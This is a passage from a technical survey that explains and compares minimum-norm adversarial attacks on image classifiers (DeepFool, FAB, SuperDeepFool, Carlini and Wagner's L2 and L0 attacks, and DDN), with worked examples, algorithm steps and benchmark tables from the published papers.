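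A change can pass this test without being the shortest. In the first section's example of a boundary that bulges towards x in two places, the changes that reach the closest point of each bulge both pass, although one has length 0.5 and the other 0.3. The shortest valid change can also fail the test at the edge of the pixel range. From (0.95, 0), that change was (0.05, 0.25), which isn't parallel to the gradient (3, 4) because x₁ could go no higher than 1. The boundary of a ReLU network can also have corners, and a corner that points towards x may be the nearest point even though the boundary has no single perpendicular direction there.

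Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, checked DeepFool for both errors on networks trained on CIFAR-10. They first scaled down its changes. A change that ends on the boundary should stop working if it is shortened at all, but on a ResNet-18 the success rate didn't drop sharply until the changes were about 10% shorter. They then measured the angle between each change and the gradient at the altered image. The average cosine, which should be 1, was 0.89 for the small LeNet but 0.14 (about 82 degrees) for the ResNet-18 and 0.21 (about 78 degrees) for a larger Wide ResNet, so on the two larger networks the changes ran almost along the boundary.

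### The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) keeps DeepFool's linear approximation but changes the point the attack steps to. The resulting attack, FAB, works for the L1, L2 and L∞ norms.

FAB first deals with the pixel range, which DeepFool ignores when it calculates a step. DeepFool clips the pixels afterwards. From (0.95, 0), it steps to (1.088, 0.184) and clips to (1, 0.184), which falls short of the boundary. FAB finds the nearest point that is both on the linear boundary and within the range, here (1, 0.25). This takes little more work than sorting the pixels. If the linear boundary lies entirely outside the range, FAB moves to the corner of the range closest to the boundary.

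The second change brings in the original image. FAB projects two points onto the linear boundary, the current point xᵢ and the original x, and takes a weighted average of the results. The weight on the original's projection is

α = dᵢ / (dᵢ + d₀), capped at a maximum

where dᵢ and d₀ are the distances of the current and original points from the linear boundary. Croce and Hein capped α at 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, because the approximation is most reliable near xᵢ, where FAB computes it, and x is usually further away. They also lengthened both projection steps by 5% to help the attack cross the true boundary.

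Unlike DeepFool, FAB continues after it finds a misclassified image. It records the image if it is the closest so far, moves 10% of the way back towards the original, and iterates again from there. Moving back shortens the change both along the boundary and towards it, but projecting the current point restores only the part towards it. On the curved example, without the 5% lengthening, the first four misclassified points are at distances of 0.354, 0.293, 0.290 and 0.287 from the original, and the minimum is 0.280. After 100 iterations, a short search along the line back to the original removes most of the remaining overshoot. The attack can then restart from a random point near the original.

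These are the average L2 distances on the networks that Croce and Hein tested, some of which had learned from adversarial images:

| Network | DeepFool | FAB |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| MNIST, trained against L∞ changes | 4.95 | 1.12 |
| MNIST, trained against L2 changes | 3.10 | 2.24 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ changes | 0.96 | 0.73 |
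| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 changes | 0.91 | 0.70 |

Carlini and Wagner's attack came within 5% of FAB on all but the second network. DeepFool was about a third worse than FAB on most of the networks and more than four times worse on the second. At a distance of 3, the second network had 84.6% robust accuracy against DeepFool but none against FAB with 100 restarts, so testing it with DeepFool alone would have made it look very robust.

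FAB takes much more computation. Each iteration takes two forward passes and one backward pass, so 100 iterations with 100 restarts come to about 30,000 queries per image. Attacking 1,000 CIFAR-10 images this way took 12,093 seconds. Using 10 restarts instead of 100 cut the time to a tenth and raised the average L2 robust accuracy over 30 combinations of network and distance only from 35.6% to 36.4%. DeepFool's average was 56.1%.

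FAB wasn't the strongest attack on every dataset. On a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, projected gradient descent, a fixed-budget attack, reduced average L2 robust accuracy to 31.8%, compared with 33.2% for FAB. Because FAB needs a gradient for every class, Croce and Hein added a version that needs less computation on datasets with many classes. It uses only the boundary with one chosen class but counts any misclassification as a success. AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, includes FAB.

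### SuperDeepFool

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, one of whom had also created DeepFool, corrected the direction of the change directly. SuperDeepFool first runs DeepFool until it reaches a misclassified point x̃. It then computes the gradient difference w at that point, between the new class and the original one, and keeps only the part of the change that is parallel to w:

x_new = x + ((x̃ − x)·w / ‖w‖₂²) w

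This projection can only shorten the change. If the network classifies x_new correctly again, DeepFool runs from there, followed by the same correction. Once the network misclassifies x_new, a line search shortens the change until it is barely large enough to fool the network.

On the curved example, DeepFool stops at (0.5, 0.375), where the gradient is (−2, 1). The projection turns the change (0.25, −0.25) into (0.3, −0.15), which still causes an error and has length 0.335. The line search then shortens it to (0.25, −0.125), the exact minimum. The result is exact only because this gradient depends on x₁ alone and DeepFool happened to reach the right value of x₁. On a real network, the direction is usually still imperfect. SuperDeepFool raised the average cosine from 0.14 to 0.72 on the ResNet-18 and from 0.21 to 0.80 on the Wide ResNet, leaving angles of about 44 and 37 degrees.

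Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also tried other ways of alternating DeepFool steps with projections. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool alone had a median L2 distance of 0.15. One projection after each DeepFool step gave 0.13, and three projections gave 0.14. Taking three DeepFool steps before each projection gave 0.11, and running DeepFool until it fooled the classifier before each projection gave 0.10. They suggest that repeated projections undo progress towards the boundary. Projection alone can shrink the change to zero.

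They then compared the attacks on larger networks. The table gives the median L2 distance, with the average number of gradient computations per image in brackets:

| Network | DeepFool | FAB | SuperDeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary Wide ResNet | 0.26 (14) | 0.11 (100) | 0.09 (25) |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 0.31 (23) | 0.10 (900) | 0.09 (37) |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 1.36 (34) | 0.81 (900) | 0.80 (49) |
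| MNIST, network trained for robustness | 5.31 (43) | 3.34 (10,000) | 1.37 (52) |

On the first three networks, SuperDeepFool's main advantage over FAB is that it needs less computation, since the distances they find differ by only 0.01 or 0.02. On the MNIST network, it also found much smaller changes than FAB, though ALMA, an augmented Lagrangian attack, reached a distance of 1.26 with 1,000 gradient computations.

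A line search alone would have corrected part of DeepFool's error. In a separate test on a Wide ResNet with ordinary training, DeepFool's distance was 0.19 rather than 0.26. A line search reduced it to 0.16, and SuperDeepFool reached 0.09. On three adversarially trained networks, the line search closed between 40% and 72% of the gap to SuperDeepFool. The shares of the error due to overshooting and to direction therefore varied widely between networks.

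Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warned in the DeepFool paper that an inaccurate attack can lead to wrong conclusions about robustness. DeepFool turned out to have the same problem. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. Max-pooling increased the median distance from 0.40 to 0.90 when measured with DeepFool, but only from 0.16 to 0.21 when measured with SuperDeepFool, so DeepFool had greatly overestimated a real effect.

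SuperDeepFool takes little compute, so it can also generate images for adversarial training. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet this way and compared it with an earlier model trained on images from another attack, DDN. The median distance to the adversarial examples FAB found was 1.03 for the new model and 0.75 for the earlier one. The new model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack was also higher, at 79.7% compared with 73% for an L2 budget of 0.4, but only 68.1% compared with 67.5% for a budget of 0.5.

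### Later variants and uses

*Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) also separates reaching the boundary from shortening the change. Its boundary projection attack reaches the boundary quickly, then reduces the distance while moving along it. *MiniFool* (2025) runs a general-purpose minimiser on an objective that includes a squared L2 distance. It accounts for the measurement uncertainty of each input feature, which suits data from physics experiments, but it needs more computation than many other attacks.

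DeepFool itself is still used where speed matters more than finding the exact minimum. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) uses it, with the original 2% overshoot, to push data points towards a model's decision boundary. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) runs it on images already detected as adversarial, as one way to correct their labels. An adversarial image that only just crossed a boundary is still close to it, so the nearest other class is often the original one.

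Newer attacks have started to replace this family for measuring robustness. Scionis and colleagues did not include DeepFool, FAB or SuperDeepFool in their 2026 pool of minimum-norm attacks. But the linear estimate remains useful as a starting point. The pool does include their own minimum-norm version of projected gradient descent, which uses a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary to set its first search radius and then adjusts the radius as it runs.

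## Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack

Szegedy and colleagues' penalty method includes the distance to the original image in what it minimises, whereas DeepFool does not account for that distance after its first step. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner returned to the penalty method, replaced its loss, optimiser and way of keeping pixels in range, and tested the alternatives against each other. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, still called the result the most effective white-box L2 attack in the literature, though a slow one.

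### A penalty that ends at the boundary

The attack is targeted, so it starts from an image x and a chosen wrong class t. It solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ)
subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The function f is zero or negative when the network assigns x + δ to class t and positive otherwise. The constant c multiplies this misclassification term, rather than the distance as in Szegedy and colleagues' formula, so a larger c puts more weight on fooling the network.

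Carlini and Wagner compared seven functions for f and chose the one they call f₆. It uses the margin, which in a targeted attack is the largest other logit minus the target's:

margin(x′) = max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′)
f₆(x′) = max(margin(x′), 0)

f₆ equals the margin while the target class trails and is zero once the target catches up, no matter how far the image then moves into the target's region.

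The linear example shows why this cut-off helps. The input (0.8, 0.9) has a margin of 2 and is 0.4 from the boundary, and the second class is the target. For a change of length s straight towards the boundary, the objective is s² + c·max(2 − 5s, 0). Its slope before the boundary is 2s − 5c, which is zero at s = 2.5c. With c = 0.1, the change stops at 0.25, where the margin is still 0.75, and the attack fails. With c = 0.16, it reaches the boundary at 0.4. Raising c further doesn't lengthen the change, because beyond 0.4 s² keeps growing while f₆ stays at 0.

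Another of the seven functions, f₇ = log(1 + exp(margin)) − log 2, is a smooth version of f₆ without the cut-off. With only two classes, it is the target's cross-entropy minus a constant, so it gives the same results as the L-BFGS example, with 1/c in place of c:

| c | f₆: length, margin afterwards | f₇: length, margin afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.186, 1.07 |
| 0.16 | 0.4, 0 | 0.265, 0.67 |
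| 0.32 | 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0 |
| 1 | 0.4, 0 | 0.621, −1.11 |
| 10 | 0.4, 0 | 1.03, −3.15 |

With f₇, only c = 0.32 gives the exact minimum. With f₆, every c from 0.16 upwards does.

The same is true on the curved example from the previous section, where the margin is x₂ − 2x₁² and DeepFool's change was 26% too long. For any c of at least 0.25, the point that minimises the f₆ objective is (0.5, 0.5), the nearest point on the boundary. The direction is correct because distance is always measured from the original image, however far the search has moved. These results describe the true minimum of the objective, but on a real network gradient descent can end in a local minimum.

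### Comparing seven loss functions

To choose f, Carlini and Wagner tested each candidate function on 1,000 random MNIST instances. They combined each function with three ways of keeping the pixels between 0 and 1: a change of variables based on tanh, clipping, and projection. For every instance, they tried 20 values of c, with 10,000 iterations of gradient descent at each. They also varied the target, which was a random wrong class in the average case, the wrong class that was easiest to reach in the best case, and the hardest in the worst case.

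These are the average-case results. Each cell gives the mean distance and the success rate:

| Function | What it penalises | tanh | Clipping | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | cross-entropy | 4.35, 100% | 5.21, 100% | 4.11, 100% |
| f₂ | the target's probability trailing the highest other one | 3.22, 44% | 8.99, 63% | 15.06, 74% |
| f₃ | a smooth version of f₂ | 3.47, 44% | 9.55, 63% | 15.84, 74% |
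| f₄ | the target's probability falling short of 0.5 | 4.03, 55% | 7.49, 71% | 7.60, 71% |
| f₅ | the negative logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58, 100% | 4.20, 100% | 3.47, 100% |
| f₆ | the target's logit trailing the highest other one | 3.47, 100% | 4.11, 100% | 3.41, 100% |
| f₇ | a smooth version of f₆ | 3.53, 100% | 4.14, 100% | 3.43, 100% |

The means cover only successful attacks. With tanh, f₂ has the lowest mean in the table, but the attack failed on 56% of the instances, which were probably the harder ones. In the worst case, its success rate fell to 18%.

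The choice of loss function mattered more than how pixels were kept within their valid range. With f₆, tanh and projection were almost equal, at 3.47 and 3.41, and clipping was about 18% worse than tanh. The three loss functions that often failed all use raw probabilities, while those that take a logarithm or work on the logits succeeded every time.

Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy (f₁) the worst of the seven functions and report a factor of three between the best and worst. Their table supports a milder verdict, since f₁ always succeeded and its mean was only 25% above that of f₆. Even 25% may overstate the difference, because the table may list squared distances, which are what the attack minimises. Its mean for f₆ is 3.47, about twice the 1.76 in the main results for the same attack on MNIST with random targets. The square roots of the best, average and worst cases for f₆ are 1.39,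 1.86 and 2.46, close to the 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60 in the main results. If the table's values are squared, f₁'s changes were only about 12% longer than f₆'s.

Errors in the printed formulas also make it unclear what f₁ and f₅ were. The paper gives f₅ as −log(2pₜ − 2), which is undefined for every probability. The formula −log(2pₜ) would work, because it reaches zero when pₜ reaches 0.5. The paper gives f₁ as 1 minus the target's cross-entropy, and minimising that would push the image away from the target. Reversing the sign of the cross-entropy would make f₁ equal to the corrected f₅ apart from a constant, yet the paper reports different results for them.

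### Why raw probabilities fail

A confident network gives the target class a probability close to zero, and small changes to the image barely change that probability. Multiplying both logits in the linear example by 7 leaves the boundary where it was but raises the margin at (0.8, 0.9) from 2 to 14, and the target's probability p drops to less than one in a million. The slope of p along the path is 35p(1 − p), which is 0.00003 at the original input and 8.75 at the boundary, about 300,000 times as steep.

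If f is 0.5 − pₜ, no single c works well at both ends of this path. Any c below about 720 leaves the search stuck near the original input, where the slope of f is so small that the distance term dominates. With c = 720, the search can move away, but at the boundary the gradient of the misclassification term is nearly 8,000 times as large as that of the distance term. If f is the margin, its slope is 35 along the whole path, and a c of 0.023 is enough to reach the boundary.

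On real networks, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰, or one millionth, at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. If the distance is not squared, the search leaves the original image only when c is greater than 1 divided by the length of the gradient, so a gradient of one millionth requires a c of about a million. This matches the average c they found for f₄, which was 10⁶. Once the image has moved a little, such a large c moves it in whichever direction lowers f fastest, and distance has almost no effect.

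They also measured the target's logit along the straight line from each original image to its adversarial version. It changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9 on the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10. A loss on the logits therefore falls at a fairly steady rate, so one value of c can balance it against the distance throughout the search.

The explanation fits the raw probabilities well, but Carlini and Wagner report the two gradients for f₁, the cross-entropy loss. In the original linear example, the target's cross-entropy is instead steepest at the start, with a slope of 4.4 that falls to 2.5 at the boundary. An untargeted attack would use the cross-entropy of the correct class, which does start almost flat. Rony and colleagues describe it growing by several orders of magnitude during a search, which makes it hard to choose a step size. The case against cross-entropy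 is therefore clearer for untargeted attacks.

Users have to give the attack access to the logits. In the instructions published with the code, Carlini (2016) asks for a model that runs the network without its softmax layer.

### Keeping every pixel in range

Unlike box-constrained L-BFGS, most optimisers for neural networks have no built-in way to limit each variable. Projection takes an ordinary step and then moves any pixel below 0 up to 0 and any pixel above 1 down to 1. This can work poorly with optimisers that use momentum, which carry over part of their earlier steps, because the pixel is no longer where the last step put it.

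Clipped gradient descent clips only the copy of the image that goes into f, not the variable being optimized. If a step pushes a pixel to 1.1, the network receives 1. Moving the pixel to 1.09 or 1.11 doesn't change f, so the slope of f with respect to that pixel is zero, even if a value below 1 would be better.

The change of variables avoids both problems. The attack searches over unrestricted numbers w and computes the image from them:

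x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every w gives a valid image. In the linear example, the input (0.8, 0.9) corresponds to w = (0.69, 1.10), and the nearest boundary point (0.56, 0.58) corresponds to w = (0.12, 0.16). Any general-purpose optimiser can search over w for the boundary point without a separate constraint on the pixel range.

The formula makes pixels near black or white hard to change. A pixel with value v changes by 2v(1 − v) per unit of w, which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel, 0.18 at v = 0.9, and zero for pure black or white. A pure black pixel would need w = −∞. Carlini (2016), in *l2_attack.py*, avoids the infinite value by shrinking the pixel values slightly before converting them. A black pixel then starts at w = −7.60, where it changes by only half a millionth per unit of w. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black. With the default step size of 0.01,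 brightening one of them to 0.1 takes several hundred steps, which may be one reason the attack needs so many iterations.

### Searching for c

Carlini and Wagner tested f₆ on MNIST with values of c from 0.01 to 100. Below 0.1, the attack rarely succeeded. Above 1, it always succeeded but found larger changes. In the linear example, by contrast, every c above 0.16 gives the same minimum.

The difference comes from gradient descent. With c = 10, the misclassification term in the linear example has a slope of 50 until the image crosses the boundary and zero after that, while the distance term pulls the image back with a slope of only 0.8. A search that moves in finite steps therefore overshoots the boundary, drifts back and overshoots again. On a network with a curved boundary, a large c also makes the first steps follow the gradient of the margin almost exactly, as DeepFool's steps do, so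 the search may reach a worse local minimum.

They therefore look for the smallest c that works. For 70% of instances, the resulting distance was within 5% of the distance at the best c, and for 98% it was within 30%.

The published code combines the parts like this:

1. Convert the image x to its starting point w₀, and set c = 0.001.
2. Starting from w₀, take up to 10,000 steps to minimise the squared distance plus c·f.
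3. After every step, check whether the network outputs the target class. If it does, and the image is the closest success so far, save it.
4. If any step succeeded with this c, try the midpoint between it and the largest c that has failed.
5. If no step succeeded, try the midpoint between this c and the smallest c that has worked, or multiply c by 10 if none has worked yet.
6. Stop after nine values of c and return the saved image.

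On the linear example, the nine values of c are 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1, 0.55, 0.325, 0.2125, 0.156 and 0.184. The first three fail, and so does 0.156, which is just below the threshold of 0.16. The pseudocode in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual of another software library, has the same outer loop but also sets an upper limit on c.

The outer search is slow, so the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* suggests fixing c. But the best value varies greatly from image to image. On MNIST, Rony and colleagues found values from 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to 2⁵ (32). When they fixed c and allowed only 100 iterations, the mean untargeted distance rose from 1.40 to 1.59 on MNIST and from 0.47 to 0.99 on ImageNet, even though they had tuned c and the step size for each dataset. Part of the increase comes from the shorter run.

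### The optimiser and random restarts

For the inner minimisation, Carlini and Wagner use Adam, a common neural-network training method that adapts each variable's step size to its recent gradients. Ordinary gradient descent, with or without momentum, found equally good solutions but took much longer. Carlini and Wagner ran 10,000 iterations in their tests, but 92% of the time Adam came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000.

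None of these optimisers reliably escapes a poor local minimum, so Carlini and Wagner also describe a version that starts from several random points. It draws them uniformly from a ball around the original image, whose radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. In 784 dimensions, more than 99.9% of the ball's volume lies in the outermost 1% of its radius, so the starting points are almost as far from the original as the best known solution, but in random directions. *l2_attack.py* omits these random starts and begins every run at the original image.

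### Confidence and rounding

With f₆, the attack stops at a tie, so the altered image only just counts as the target class. The final version of the attack adds a confidence parameter κ (kappa):

f(x′) = max(margin(x′), −κ)

The loss now keeps falling until the target leads by κ. Setting κ = 1 in the linear example lengthens the change from 0.4 to 0.6 and raises the target's probability from 0.5 to 0.73. Carlini and Wagner use κ = 0 when they measure distances.

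A larger κ makes the images more likely to fool other networks. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data and attacked the first. The share of images that also fooled the second rose steadily from κ = 0 to κ = 20, where it was close to 100%. When they trained the second network with defensive distillation, a method meant to make it more robust, they needed κ = 40 to reach 100%. These values don't carry over to other models, because κ is in units of logits. If all the logits were multiplied by 7, as in the earlier example, κ would have to be seven times as large to produce the same change to the image.

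The attack works with continuous values, but an ordinary image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Rounding the attack's output can therefore move an image back across a boundary it had only just crossed. Carlini and Wagner repair such images by changing one value at a time by a whole level until the attack works again, and they report that this never failed.

Rounding to whole brightness levels matters more for smaller changes. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner's attack reached a mean distance of 0.32 on images with 268,203 values. If that change were spread evenly, each value would move by about 0.16 of a level, and rounding would erase it. An image made of whole levels can be that close to the original only if at most about 6,659 values, or 2.5%, differ.

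In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) rounded all their adversarial images to whole levels. Carlini and Wagner's attack still succeeded every time on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it succeeded for 90% of images with one choice of target and 97% with a harder target. The changes for the harder target were larger (1.03 on average, versus 0.67), which may have helped more of them survive the rounding.

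### Freezing pixels to minimise L0

Carlini and Wagner also use the L2 attack to build an attack on the L0 norm, which gradient descent can't minimise directly. They run the L2 attack, find the pixel that contributes least, freeze it at its original value and run the L2 attack again on the remaining pixels. They repeat this until the L2 attack fails, then return the last successful image.

To estimate a pixel's contribution, Carlini and Wagner multiply its change by the slope of f at the altered image. In the linear example, the L2 attack changes the input by (−0.24, −0.32), and the slopes are 3 and 4. The products, −0.72 and −1.28, add up to the full drop of 2 in the margin. The first feature contributes less, so the attack freezes it. The second run succeeds by lowering x₂ alone by 0.5. Freezing x₂ as well would leave nothing to change, so the attack returns (0, −0.5), with an L0 norm of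 1.

The paper's formula picks the pixel with the smallest product to freeze. Read literally, that would be the most useful pixel, because useful pixels have negative products. The code in *l0_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016) uses absolute values instead and freezes several pixels per round to save time. Ranking pixels by the size of their change alone is simpler, but Carlini and Wagner found that it left 1.5 times as many pixels changed.

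Each round starts from the previous round's solution, since freezing one more pixel usually changes the answer only slightly. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the attack first adjusts that solution to respect the newly frozen pixels. Carlini and Wagner say this makes the L0 attack about as fast as the L2 attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But Xu and colleagues, who used the original code, measured 367 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for L0 and 10.4 for L2. Part of that gap is probably because the L2 code can process many images at once.

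With random targets, the L0 attack changed an average of 16 pixels on MNIST, 13 on CIFAR-10 and 410 on ImageNet. The best earlier method, the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack, grows a set of changed pixels, whereas the L0 attack shrinks one. It changed 45 pixels on MNIST and 58 on CIFAR-10, and took too much computation to run on ImageNet. Because the L0 attack freezes pixels greedily, one after another, a smaller set may exist.

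### How close the L2 attack gets

Carlini and Wagner compared their L2 attack with their own implementation of DeepFool, using 1,000 images from each dataset. The table gives mean L2 distances:

| Dataset | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target | DeepFool (untargeted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 0.91 |

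Both attacks succeeded on every image. DeepFool may choose any wrong class, so the fair comparison is with the easiest-target column. DeepFool's changes were 1.6 times as long as Carlini and Wagner's on MNIST, 5 times as long on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 times as long on ImageNet. For ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner sampled only 100 of the 1,000 classes, so trying all of them might have reduced the 0.32.

The CIFAR-10 result is odd, because DeepFool's changes were longer than those Carlini and Wagner's attack needed for the hardest target. Rony and colleagues later repeated the comparison with a public implementation of DeepFool. They ran the untargeted version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses the correct class's margin instead of the targeted one. They also tested larger networks and networks that Madry and colleagues had trained on adversarial images:

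| Network | Carlini and Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 1.40 | 1.97 |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 2.08 | 4.96 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 0.154 | 0.180 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.134 | 0.509 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained Wide ResNet | 0.69 | 1.49 |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 0.469 | 0.380 |

The first, third and last rows use the same network designs as Carlini and Wagner's own tests. With the same design on CIFAR-10, the gap between DeepFool and their attack shrank from a factor of 5 to 17%, so much of the original difference may have come from the implementation of DeepFool. Their attack still had a large advantage on the Wide ResNet and on both adversarially trained networks. On the ordinary MNIST network, DeepFool failed on about a quarter of the images, and its mean excludes them.

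On ImageNet, DeepFool did better than Carlini and Wagner's attack. Rony and colleagues ran the latter as one untargeted attack and got 0.469, whereas Carlini and Wagner had reached 0.32 on the same network by attacking 100 separate targets per image and keeping the closest result. This fits Carlini and Wagner's view that an untargeted attack is a less accurate shortcut, though the two groups used different images. It also means that the attack's results depend a good deal on how someone runs it.

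Closer adversarial examples can also look less like the target class. Carlini and Wagner started from a completely black image and, for each digit, searched for the smallest change that would make the MNIST network classify the image as that digit. None of the resulting images was recognisable as its target digit, whereas an earlier attack had produced a recognisable 0, 2, 3 and 5 this way.

### What the search costs

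Carlini and Wagner say their L2 attack is typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones. They give no exact times because they had written only some of the attacks to run on many images in parallel, but they report that no attack took more than a few minutes per image.

Xu and colleagues' timings show that an attack's speed depends heavily on its implementation. With the original code for both attacks, Carlini and Wagner's took 10.4 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and DeepFool took 0.4. On ImageNet, DeepFool was slower, taking 60.2 seconds to Carlini and Wagner's 20.6.

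Counting gradient computations avoids this problem. Rony and colleagues report these averages for the untargeted attacks on networks with ordinary training:

| Dataset | Carlini and Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 54,007 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36,009 | 25 |
| ImageNet | 21,309 | 41 |

By this measure, Carlini and Wagner's attack needs about 500 to 1,400 times as much computation. On a single graphics processor, attacking 1,000 images took 14 minutes on MNIST, 30 minutes on CIFAR-10 and more than 35 hours on ImageNet. That is acceptable for a one-off test of a small model, but Rony and colleagues consider the attack impractical for adversarial training, which needs new adversarial images throughout the training run.

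## Faster search by adjusting the size of the change: DDN and FMN

Most of the computation in Carlini and Wagner's attack goes into the search for c, because each value of c needs its own long minimisation. Rony and colleagues dropped c and instead used a radius ε, the length of the change.

Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN) starts from the observation that fixed-budget attacks are easier than minimum-norm attacks. If a gradient step makes δ longer than the allowed radius, a fixed-budget attack can simply scale δ back, but a minimum-norm attack has no equally simple way to turn a correctly classified image into a misclassified one. However, nobody knows the right radius in advance, and running a complete fixed-budget attack at one radius after another would bring back the slow outer search. DDN instead adjusts the radius after every gradient step, shrinking it if the current image fools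 the network and enlarging it if not. The radius sets the length of the change, so the gradient determines only its direction.

### The DDN algorithm

For an untargeted attack, the steps are:

1. Set δ = 0 and ε = 1.
2. At the current image, compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the correct class, and rescale it to length α.
3. Add the rescaled gradient to δ, which raises the loss.
4. If the current image, before this step, already fooled the network, multiply ε by 1 − γ. Otherwise multiply it by 1 + γ.
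5. Rescale δ so that its length is exactly ε.
6. Clip x + δ to the pixel range and round each value to one of the 256 levels of an ordinary image file.
7. Reduce α and return to step 2. After K iterations, return the closest image that fooled the network.

A targeted attack subtracts the gradient of the target class's cross-entropy in step 3. The pseudocode doesn't store the rescaled δ for the next iteration, but in the accompanying text each step starts from the rescaled image.

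Rony and colleagues used γ = 0.05 and ran the attack for 100, 300 or 1,000 iterations. The step size α started at 1 and fell to 0.01 along half a cosine wave, slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again at the end.

DDN can use cross-entropy despite the problems described in the previous section. The rescaling in step 2 makes the length of each step independent of the size of the gradient. The loss can also grow without limit, but DDN has no distance term for it to outweigh, and step 4 depends only on the predicted class.

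### DDN on the linear example

At (0.8, 0.9), the original linear classifier has a margin of 2, and the boundary is 0.4 away. The gradient points the same way everywhere, so DDN has the right direction from the first step and only needs to find the length. Leaving out the rounding, a run with γ = 0.05 includes these iterations:

| Iteration | Radius | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | −3.25 | succeeds |
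| 2 | 0.998 | −2.99 | succeeds |
| 10 | 0.662 | −1.31 | succeeds |
| 19 | 0.417 | −0.085 | succeeds |
| 20 | 0.396 | 0.019 | fails |
| 21 | 0.416 | −0.080 | succeeds |
| 51 | 0.4007 | −0.004 | succeeds |
| 92 | 0.4002 | −0.001 | succeeds |

The first radius is 1.05 because the original image counts as a failure. It then takes 19 successes in a row for the radius to fall below 0.4, when it reaches 0.396. The radius then fluctuates around the answer.

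Each pair of opposite updates leaves the radius 0.25% smaller, because 1.05 × 0.95 is 0.9975, as Rony and colleagues note. Without this gradual decrease, the attack would alternate between 0.417 and 0.396 forever, and its best change would be 4% too long. Instead, the successful radii fall from 0.417 to 0.4007 over 32 iterations. The next one, 0.3997, is just too short, so the radius rises again to about 0.42 and the slow descent restarts. By iteration 92 the best change is only 0.05% longer than the minimum.

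Reaching this precision takes many iterations. A run that ended at iteration 21 would return 0.416. With a fixed γ, the updates stay equally coarse throughout the run, so only the slight imbalance between increases and decreases refines the result.

Rony and colleagues chose γ so that the radius could fall from 1 to 1.5/255 within 100 iterations, which requires a γ of about 0.05. The lower limit comes from rounding. The smallest change to an image file moves one value by one level, an L2 norm of 1/255, and after rounding, any change of one value by less than 1.5/255 counts as one level. A smaller γ would give finer updates, but the search might not reach the closest examples in time.

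### How the direction improves

On a real network, the direction also has to change. In the curved example from the DeepFool section, the margin is x₂ − 2x₁², the input is (0.25, 0.625), and DeepFool's change is (0.25, −0.25). At the altered image, the margin falls fastest in the direction (2, −1). Adding a step of length 0.1 in that direction turns the change by about 4 degrees towards the shortest one. The image is still misclassified when the new change is rescaled to a length of 0.336, 5% less than the original 0.354.

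The change stops turning when the gradient step is parallel to it, because the step then alters only the change's length, which step 5 of the algorithm resets. If this happens at the boundary, the change is perpendicular to the boundary, as the shortest change must be. DDN can therefore correct the error in direction that DeepFool leaves, though it can still settle at the farther of two bulges in the boundary.

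The step size α in DDN doesn't depend on the radius. On CIFAR-10, typical minimum distances are around 0.15, and α stays above that for about three quarters of the run. While the step is longer than the whole change, the latest gradient mostly determines the new direction, and only the last quarter of the run makes small corrections. Shrinking the radius from 1.05 to below 0.15 also takes at least 38 iterations, over a third of a 100-iteration run.

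### Distances and running times

Rony and colleagues compared DDN with their own port of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which tried nine values of c with up to 10,000 iterations each. The table gives the mean L2 distance for untargeted attacks and the time to attack 1,000 images on one graphics processor:

| Dataset | Carlini and Wagner | DDN, 100 iterations | DDN, 1,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
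| MNIST | 1.396, 857 s | 1.456, 1.5 s | 1.424, 14.9 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.154, 1,793 s | 0.150, 4.7 s | 0.148, 47.6 s |
| ImageNet | 0.469, 127,756 s | 0.383, 594 s | 0.362, 5,934 s |

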